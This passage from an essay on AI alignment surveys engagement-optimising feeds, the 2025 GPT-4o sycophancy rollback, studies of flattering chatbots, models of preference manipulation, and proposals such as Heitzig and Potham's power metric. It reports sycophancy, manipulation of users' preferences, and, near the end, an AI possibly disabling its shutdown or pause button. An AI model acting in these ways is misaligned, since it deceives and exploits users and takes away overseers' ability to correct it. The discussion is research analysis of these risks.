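With v at 1.5, W at 1 and q at 0.9, making the content more moreish has these effects:

| p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 4/5 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | The user stays away | 0 |

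A platform that measures only the length of visits will record every step down to the fourth row as an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p varies, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. Beyond that point the user abruptly quits, and the platform can't predict this from its records. But a visit of 15 items can also be good for the user. If p is zero and the forward-looking self stays interested for longer, with q at 14/15, the user also looks at 15 items and gets a benefit of 7.5.

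Moreish content can also be better. Suppose v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p. The benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero only when p reaches about 0.9. A platform that avoided all moreish content would therefore miss the greatest benefit.

The model assumes that benefit should be measured by the preferences of the forward-looking self. It also assumes that this self correctly predicts how long it will be stuck, and stays away when a visit isn't worth it. Someone who underestimated the pull of the next video would keep coming back, and could end up worse off overall.

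*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X) and collected the first ten tweets its algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated each tweet without knowing which set it came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

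Readers liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The tweets it chose expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Yet Twitter's experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. So engagement was a poor guide to readers' stated preferences about political tweets, though not about tweets in general.

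The researchers then built a feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. If those attacks appeal to a weakness, then asking people what they want doesn't filter it out. (The feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with more to choose from might do better.)

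### Do feeds make people more predictable?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that a feed algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views may be especially predictable. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, argues that a recommender trained to plan far ahead has a direct incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. But the incentive doesn't show that real feeds plan that far ahead or have learned to change preferences in this way.

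Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, tested a version of the claim on Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018, using a measure of how hard it is for a user to change preferences. Among users who had changed their preferences, doing so became significantly harder over the period. The finding fits Russell's hypothesis, but Amazon, its customers and the book trade all changed in those 20 years, and the study had no comparison group without recommendations.

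Other evidence is mixed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study in which recommendations based on similar customers' purchases led individuals to buy a wider range of products, but also made customers more like each other. Buying a wider range might make a person harder to predict, while being more like other customers might make them easier to predict. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on people's hostility towards the other political side, up to three months after the experiments began. They also cite research showing that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, not only through recommendations.

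None of these studies measured whether a feed made individual users' clicks easier to predict. A proper test would randomly assign people to different feeds for a long time, then compare how well one fixed model predicts each group's clicks. Until somebody does this, Russell's claim is a plausible hypothesis about what such systems could learn to do.

### Chatbots that flatter

The evidence is more direct for chatbots. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree with people. It also encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

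OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. In an earlier statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

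Other models flatter users too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

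The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. When people read a single reply about an imaginary dispute, the differences were larger, at 43% to 62% for feeling right and 21% to 28% for willingness to repair. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference to either.

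People also preferred the system that flattered them. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint with the same title reports that participants rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. A system trained on such ratings would learn to flatter.

These figures compare a flattering AI with a critical one. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few good advisers would do every time. Some of the difference may come from the critical version making people feel worse, and a version that weighed both sides might have been as popular as the flattering one. The study also measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised.

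Other research mostly supports this. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which talking to an agreeable model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also thought themselves more intelligent and empathetic afterwards, and rated the agreeable replies higher. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites studies in which more agreement did not always increase trust. The effect depended on the task and on how the model expressed agreement.

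A liking for flattery may reflect what a person values, or it may be a weakness. Someone who shows a chatbot a poem they wrote for fun may only want praise. But Cheng and colleagues' participants called the flattering model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many of them wanted an honest opinion and thought they were getting it. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) also cites evidence that people seldom notice flattery. When users who want an honest opinion rate a flattering reply highly, their rating rests on a false belief about the reply, so a developer who trains on it is not giving them what they asked for.

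### Which self should a system serve?

A flattering chatbot can change the person who rates it, so a developer has to decide whether to rely on that person's judgment from before or after the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of someone with health problems who asks an AI assistant to refuse all their future requests for junk food, but later tells it to ignore that rule and order them some.

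The assistant could obey the person's present request for food, but if it always did that, nobody could use it to guard against future temptation. It could hold the person to their earlier rule, but people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. Or it could do what they would want after careful reflection, but it can only estimate what that is.

People often learn from experience, which may be a reason to serve the later self. But an assistant trained to maximise a person's future satisfaction might learn that soothing their worries about health works better than nagging them to eat well. The person would then eat badly and feel content, although their earlier self would have been horrified.

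Philosophers studied a similar problem, adaptive preferences, long before AI assistants existed. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes in response to what is available, usually by ceasing to want what they can't have. The standard example is the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster distinguished this process, which people don't notice, from deliberately training oneself to like what one can get.

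Adapting one's wants to one's circumstances is not always bad. A person who can no longer walk may come to care more about music than hiking, and would gain nothing from a machine that kept reminding them of the hills. But because wants can adapt, satisfaction is an unreliable measure of how well a system serves people. If someone has six of the ten things they want, a machine could raise their satisfaction from 60% to 100% by supplying the other four, or by keeping those four out of sight until the person stops wanting them. Both methods score the same if only the percentage counts, and the second may be easier.

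### Eight objectives for people who change

Carroll and colleagues built a model in which the reward function itself can change. In the usual model, an action changes the state of the world, s. In theirs, it can also change the person's state of mind, θ, which determines the reward function they judge by:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In their main example, a system can show a user conspiracy theories or do nothing. The user at first rates the theories −100, but seeing them once makes him a believer, and he then rates them +100. If doing nothing scores zero and the system adds up his ratings as they come in, showing him theories ten times scores −100 + 9 · 100 = 800. The system scores higher than it would by doing nothing if it shows them at least three times.

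His original self would want the system never to show him the theories, and the believer would want it always to show them, so no policy is best for both. We also can't tell from the numbers alone which self is right, because they could be exactly the same if the system were teaching him to enjoy opera, and many people would approve of that.

A designer must therefore choose whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing.

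| Objective | Who judges | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Turning them into someone easier to satisfy can pay |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Any influence counts as good if they approve of it afterwards |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Early preferences get locked in, or the later self is miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them improve on that course, and may still push them off it |
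| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person, such as their reflective self | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
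| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Real-time reward resembles the total clicks that recommenders maximise. Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of cases that if a permanent change would lead people to give higher average ratings than they ever could without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. If the change loses 100 points once and then gains one point per day, the gains make up for the loss after 100 days.

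Final reward resembles the usual way of training chatbots, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or changed their minds. In the conspiracy example, final reward favours showing the theories even if the system acts only once, because the person, now a believer, gives that action +100.

A system judged only by a person's original preferences can still have an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and hates it. The assistant then keeps him at it because his original preferences still favor it. Judging the assistant by the preferences he would have had without it doesn't help,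 since he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. Giving his ambition priority over his other preferences doesn't help either.

A system that plans only one step ahead cannot plan a slow campaign to change what a user wants, but it can still show clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and reduces the user's trust later. A system that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait, but it might learn to change what the user wants over time.

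ParetoUD, which the researchers propose themselves, does permit influence, but only if every version of the person would accept the result. For each state of mind θ that the person could reach, the system's policy π must satisfy

expected reward of π, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing, judged by θ

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. A reading tutor might pass if the child who dislikes lessons and the adult who loves books both prefer the results to having no tutor. Showing conspiracy theories fails because the original self objects. But any single version can veto a policy, so the tutor also fails if one reachable self hates being taught. In the conspiracy example, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

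These examples are tiny and show only that each objective can fail, not that it usually would. But Carroll and colleagues gave the system perfect knowledge of every version of the person and of how each action would change them, so better learning would not remove the failures. It would also be hard to determine what "doing nothing" means for a real system. For a chatbot, it might mean refusing to answer, giving a bland answer or not existing, and the person might develop differently in each case.

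The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without having settled which version of a person to serve. Friends, teachers and therapists all change people, often for the better. But a friend usually gains little from making someone easier to please, while a system trained on clicks or approval scores higher for doing so.

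## Aiming at something other than raw preferences

If satisfying people's preferences can mean exploiting their weaknesses or changing what they want, designers might choose a different target. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things a system could follow. Suppose a man tells his assistant to order every doughnut the bakery has left. He wants to eat one, wrongly believing they are sugar-free, and wants the rest so that a colleague gets none.

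| What the system follows | What it orders |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Every doughnut, including 300 in the freezer |
| Expressed intentions | The dozen on the counter, which are the ones he had in mind |
| Revealed preferences | Doughnuts, since he usually picks them, and the whole dozen if he has hoarded them before |
| Informed preferences | Something sugar-free for him, and still the dozen to keep from his colleague |
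| Interests | A lunch that is good for him, since hoarding doughnuts does him no good |
| Values | Something sugar-free for him, with the doughnuts left for the colleague, if the system's moral principles condemn spite |

Better information would correct his false belief, but the system can disregard his spite only if it has a view about what is good for him or which wants it should help satisfy.

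### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. Giving him box A doesn't help him, because the diamond is in box B and he would ask for that box if he knew. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would decide under better conditions, and proposes that a powerful AI work out, or extrapolate, the volition of humanity.

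Better conditions include being the person one wishes to be, as well as having better information. Fred also wants to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but this is a made-up excuse for hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he did, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, relying on Fred's own wish to be a better person. Harsanyi would exclude Fred's malice whatever Fred thought of it.

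This doesn't work for somebody who would still endorse his hatred after that reflection. Yudkowsky's proposal deals with him at a later stage, when the AI combines everyone's volitions. The AI acts where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and few people's wishes conflict with them, and Steve is probably not the only one who objects to murder. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

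Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to decide how far to trust an extrapolation of what a person would want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when somebody would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can predict is a 30% chance that the person will want a banana tomorrow. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

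All three make the AI more cautious, especially about making things happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our extrapolated selves, in the very distant future, would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand now. Yudkowsky doesn't think the AI should therefore urge cheesecake on people today, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

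He called the measures ad hoc, and within days he had changed his mind about the proposal's purpose. He now saw the extrapolation as a first step toward finding out what sort of system people would want, which might be entirely different from the one proposed.

### Reading two books in a different order

This works best if different ways of becoming wiser lead to the same conclusions. Suppose a woman rates how acceptable it is to eat meat at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. One book argues against eating meat and moves any reader halfway from their present view towards 0. Another argues for it and moves them halfway towards 100. If she reads the book against meat first, she goes from 50 to 25 and then to 62.5. If she reads it second, she goes from 50 to 75 and then to 37.5. Which side of the question she ends up on depends on the order in which she reads them. Rereading them doesn't help, because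 if she keeps alternating, her view will eventually swing between about 33 and 67.

A more careful reader would notice the effect of the order and correct for it. The AI could instead predict what that reader would want, but its designers would then have to decide what counts as careful. One designer might think she would become wiser by attending a philosophy seminar, and another by attending church. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to corrected preferences in general, arguing that nothing in the preferences themselves determines what counts as full information.

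The example shows that reflection could lead to different answers, not that it usually does. On plain facts, such as where the diamond is, nearly any way of reflecting leads to the same answer. Agreement is less likely when people change in ways that don't make them better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the examples of gradual drift and deliberately adopting a new way of life. Someone who becomes a monk and someone who becomes a banker may each approve of who they have become, without either being mistaken about the facts.

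Yudkowsky left open whether different reasonable ways of setting up the extrapolation would reach the same endpoint. His proposed AI would treat divergence as spread and keep options open until people have decided. That is a sensible precaution, but the method therefore gives the least guidance on questions where people have not yet formed a preference, such as the distant future.

He also thought people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, because we are bad at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". He didn't apply the same limit to the AI. But if the AI's extrapolation goes too far for anyone alive to follow, people have no direct way to check whether it has made the same error.

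### Letting people weigh their own preferences

Stuart Armstrong's programme starts closer to the person as they are now. The Future of Life Institute describes it as a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring. Armstrong looks for partial preferences within a person's mental picture of the world. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. In theory, the AI then combines millions of these into one utility function, adjusting the weight of each according to the person's views about their own preferences.

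Suppose a woman's wish for doughnuts has a weight of 3 and her wish to eat well has a weight of 2. On those weights alone, the AI would favor doughnuts. But if she also wants her cravings to count for half as much, the first weight falls to 1.5 and the AI would favor eating well. So the method can resolve some contradictions without an outsider deciding which wish is mistaken. It treats false beliefs similarly. If a man wants to date somebody because he thinks it will make him happy and respected, the AI gives weight to happiness and respect, and steers him away if the relationship would bring neither.

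Her envy of a colleague would lose weight in the same way if she wished she were not envious, but it would keep its full weight if she were proud of it. Combining her preferences with other people's does not solve this. *Combining individual preference utility functions* considers adding up everyone's preferences, weighted by intensity, and objects that many of them concern how other people live. These include wanting others to have basic human rights as well as wanting them to adopt one's religion, so a designer can't just delete them all.

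People's views about their own preferences can also conflict. Someone may want simple moral principles but fear they would leave out something important. Armstrong proposes that designers provide a default way of combining preferences, which the person's views then modify. Reasonable defaults could give different results, and he aims for an adequate result rather than the single correct one.

He argues that even a poor approximation would prevent obvious disasters. An AI that noticed relationships sometimes hurt would not abolish them, because it could easily tell that people's other preferences rule out total loneliness. This is persuasive for outcomes that nearly everyone would reject, but it helps less when a partial preference has to cover unfamiliar cases. For example, somebody may want the world to contain more happy experiences without knowing how to tell which machines or animals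 could have them.

People may also reject the result. If a machine announces someone's true preferences, they may well reply that no machine can tell them what they want. Armstrong has suggested that, if the result was safe enough, it might be right for the machine to nudge people subtly towards it. But a machine allowed to do this could change people to fit its description of them.

### The values behind a preference

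A ranking shows that a person prefers one thing to another, but not why. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone may rank their career above their relationships because they are ambitious or because they are giving in to social pressure.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat preferences as evidence of a person's values rather than as the thing to satisfy. In their model, people judge the options by separate standards, such as honesty or comfort, then weigh these standards against each other if they can, and finally act. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may be unable to weigh freedom against security. A system that used this model would not need to invent a ranking, and could help the person see what they would give up with each choice.

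The same paper recommends assuming that people's errors come from a sensible use of limited time and attention, an idea known as resource rationality. A learner that assumes this gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer, so it would usually favor the dieter's plan over the doughnut bought in a hurry. The assumption also gives grounds to doubt that somebody is working hard to defeat their own wishes. It is plausible but could be wrong, and long deliberation doesn't guarantee wisdom, since envious people can brood for years.

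Edelman and colleagues want designers to go further and specify what can count as a value. They call the result a thick model of value. In one example they describe, Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer got people to reflect on what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it was kind or supportive. A vote on the answer would have divided people, and a request for principles might have produced slogans such as "pro-life".

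Under this method, a consideration counts as a value only if it guides a person's choices and isn't just a means to something else. Wanting to get rich doesn't count if the person wants money only for what it buys. The method can also help with contradictions. When honesty and tact conflict, a broader value such as respect for the listener may explain when each should give way.

It is less clear that this keeps out ill will. A woman who wants the best garden in the street may want it for its own sake and choose her plants accordingly. Her wish to outrank the neighbours then meets both conditions. Edelman and colleagues also describe a stricter test, under which a consideration must remain beneficial from many people's standpoints. Envy would probably fail that test, but some kinds of ambition might too, so a designer has to decide whether to apply it.

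An interview can also create the value it records, just as a survey question can create a preference. Edelman and colleagues raise this problem against methods that collect values as plain text, where it is hard to tell a user's own wish from a suggestion the user accepted. A more structured interview reduces the influence of slogans, but it may not reduce the influence of the interviewer. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

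### What a good assistant would do

Developers collecting chatbot ratings often ask raters which answer is more helpful or more truthful, not which one they would like to receive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers already train systems to meet standards, even though developers call this learning preferences. They propose that developers do this openly, with standards that suit each system's purpose. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would.

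In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows exactly what the person wants, or pretend that every hard choice has a best answer. It understands that a person's values can matter more than their immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people. If an angry user wants to hurt somebody, it may try to calm him down, and it may refuse if he asks it to do the harm.

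This addresses all four failings, and sometimes gives practical advice where a formula gave none. If the dieter orders a doughnut at noon, a good human assistant might mention the morning's resolution once and then place the order. But most of the difficult judgments depend on how words such as "manipulating" are interpreted. An assistant that reminds the dieter five times may be loyal to their values or bullying them, and training it to tell the difference requires examples that somebody has judged.

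Gabriel also favours moral principles as the target. He prefers them to people's interests, such as health, education and friendship, because stealing can be in a person's interest and because interests alone don't determine how to trade one person's good against another's. There is, however, more agreement about interests than about most moral questions. A principle can combine several of the targets in his comparison. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, a system would do what its user wanted unless this harmed someone else. Principles can also cover animals and people not yet born, who give the system no instructions.

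### Who settles the norms

People hold many reasonable moral views, so Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles. He doesn't think designers should look for the true moral theory and program it into machines.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its norms, but they recognise that these people may not agree. When a system has little effect on outsiders, they see no great loss if each group runs its own. In other cases, a system could follow the norms that people would agree to if they bargained. It must then predict the outcome of an imaginary negotiation, which might depend on who spoke first, just as the woman's view of meat depended on which book she read first.

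Bias can return through the people who interpret the norms. If most raters of harm don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system trained on their majority judgments won't detect it either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to those whom the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it. In another of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that produces copyrighted stories, and the researchers consider giving copyright holders a veto.

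Envy can also influence the norms people agree on. Suppose eleven people who envy Bob's swimming pool vote to ban pools in their street and call the ban a norm of modesty. Giving more weight to those most affected might even help the eleven, because the pool upsets them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss, is whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle. Bob could reject a ban based only on envy, but perhaps not one based on a water shortage. The test gives the right result here because envy is not a reasonable ground for limiting what Bob may do. That is a moral judgment like Harsanyi's, but it is made when people set the norm rather than when a machine adds up their preferences.

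### Keeping options open without learning goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid asking what people want. Their AI neither knows nor estimates anyone's actual goals. It tries to increase people's power, which Heitzig and Potham define as the ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. For one person, in one situation, the measure is

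W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

Here g is a possible goal, and V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, given what they know, their habits and errors, and how others behave. The sum covers all the goals they might have. Setting ζ (zeta) above 1 makes reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham set it to 2 in their experiment.

Someone who can choose between two goals and be certain of achieving either has log₂ 2, or 1 bit, of power. If they must instead choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, they have four possible goals and can achieve any one of them with a probability of at most one half. The squares of these probabilities sum to 4 · (1/2)², or 1, so their power is log₂ 1, or zero bits.

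To combine the results for different people, the AI takes the sum inside each person's logarithm, X, and tries to keep the total of 1/X low. (The full formula also discourages large swings in power over time.) If two people have two certain options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one has a single option and the other has a million, the total is slightly above 1, which is worse. However many options the AI gives the second person, it can't make up for reducing the first person's options from two to one.

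Adding options doesn't always add power, because people make mistakes when they have too many. If a person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With ζ at 2, this is about six options for someone with a β of 2 and 19 for someone with a β of 3. The AI also has a reason to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In one simple case, where the person errs 10% of the time, it asks twice and then obeys.

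Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in one small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and the green square they wanted to reach. The AI did not know the person's goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside. The measure can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a simple world, though opening a door is almost the only way to help there.

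The approach avoids several of the problems with inferring preferences. A person's mistakes can't mislead the AI about what they want, because it isn't trying to find out. It also assumes that their goals may change at any time. The approach handles ignorance best, since someone who has never tried durian still gains an option when the shop starts selling it. But the AI still needs a model of how people err to estimate what they could achieve. If it overestimates someone's β, it will offer them more choices than they can handle.

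Ill will is harder for the formula to handle. Suppose Ann and Bob can each reach four goals with certainty. The AI can let Ann reach a fifth, draining Bob's pool, but Bob would then lose one of his. The total of 1/X would rise from 0.50 to about 0.53, so the AI refuses. But if Bob starts with 20 goals, the total would fall from 0.30 to about 0.25, so the AI helps Ann. The formula favours the person with fewer options, whether or not her goal is spiteful.

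It also gives every goal the same importance. A person who lost the chance to see their children but gained two television channels would have more measured power if each counts as one goal. Designers could choose the list of goals more carefully, but they would then have to judge which goals matter, and Heitzig and Potham want the AI to rely on such judgments as little as possible.

Heitzig and Potham list further problems with their own approach. While trying to increase people's power, the AI could end up with more power than they have, for instance if only it can use some of its discoveries. It might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them achieve more. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, and if it considered itself very helpful, it might disable its pause button too. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach and for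 tests with real people. Disabling the pause button seems the most serious problem, because an AI that wrongly thought it was helping could prevent people from correcting it.

### Written principles for language models

Developers of language models can more directly write down how the model should behave. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules first, then instructions from businesses that use its models, then instructions from users. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic gives reasons for most of what it asks and lists only a few absolute prohibitions.

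Written principles can address the four failings explicitly. Both companies instruct their models not to flatter people, even though raters often like flattery. Anthropic's document allows for reliance on the model, but only in ways users would endorse on reflection, which is a modest version of corrected preferences. A developer can also tell a model to refuse requests to hurt others, or to admit that it doesn't know what a user wants.

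This would achieve little if models could not understand the principles. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that a list of ten commandments makes sense only to a reader who already has a human mind. People have hundreds of drives, and a machine that followed ten rules would ignore everything else they care about. Language models have weakened that argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that models learn roughly what words such as "helpful" and "honest" mean from their training text, so a short principle can convey much that it doesn't spell out. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as most people. If that is right, designers have much less need to infer ordinary human values from people's error-prone choices.

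But an agent can understand a value without acting on it. A swindler, for example, may understand very well what his victims care about. Yudkowsky had already said that the main difficulty was building a powerful system that would reliably pursue any chosen goal without disaster.

Understanding people's values also doesn't settle which of them to act on. A model can probably describe how a priest, a doctor and a feminist would each want it to answer the girl who is considering an abortion, but even a perfect description would not give it a reason to follow one of them. Gabriel uses Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" to argue that more data about what people believe would not settle the matter, because they could be mistaken. When a company writes the principles, it chooses which values to follow on behalf of everyone who uses the model, unless it gives them a say.

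Edelman and colleagues doubt that ordinary text is precise enough to guide a model reliably. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam and the model's principle is to be helpful. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. If the developer adds "be safe" after an accident, the model might refuse all medical questions. This criticism is strongest against short lists of virtues. A long document that gives reasons, examples and an order of priority resolves many such cases, but the developer still has to test how the model interprets it.

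A general document such as a constitution can't contain what each user wants. If Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop on her flight, the model has to learn that by asking her or from what she books. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, and treat this as a separate task from learning how to help. A principle against exploiting people's weaknesses also protects Alice only if the model can recognise her weaknesses. If she books overnight flights because she forgets how badly she sleeps on them, the model has to work out that this is a mistake and not a preference.
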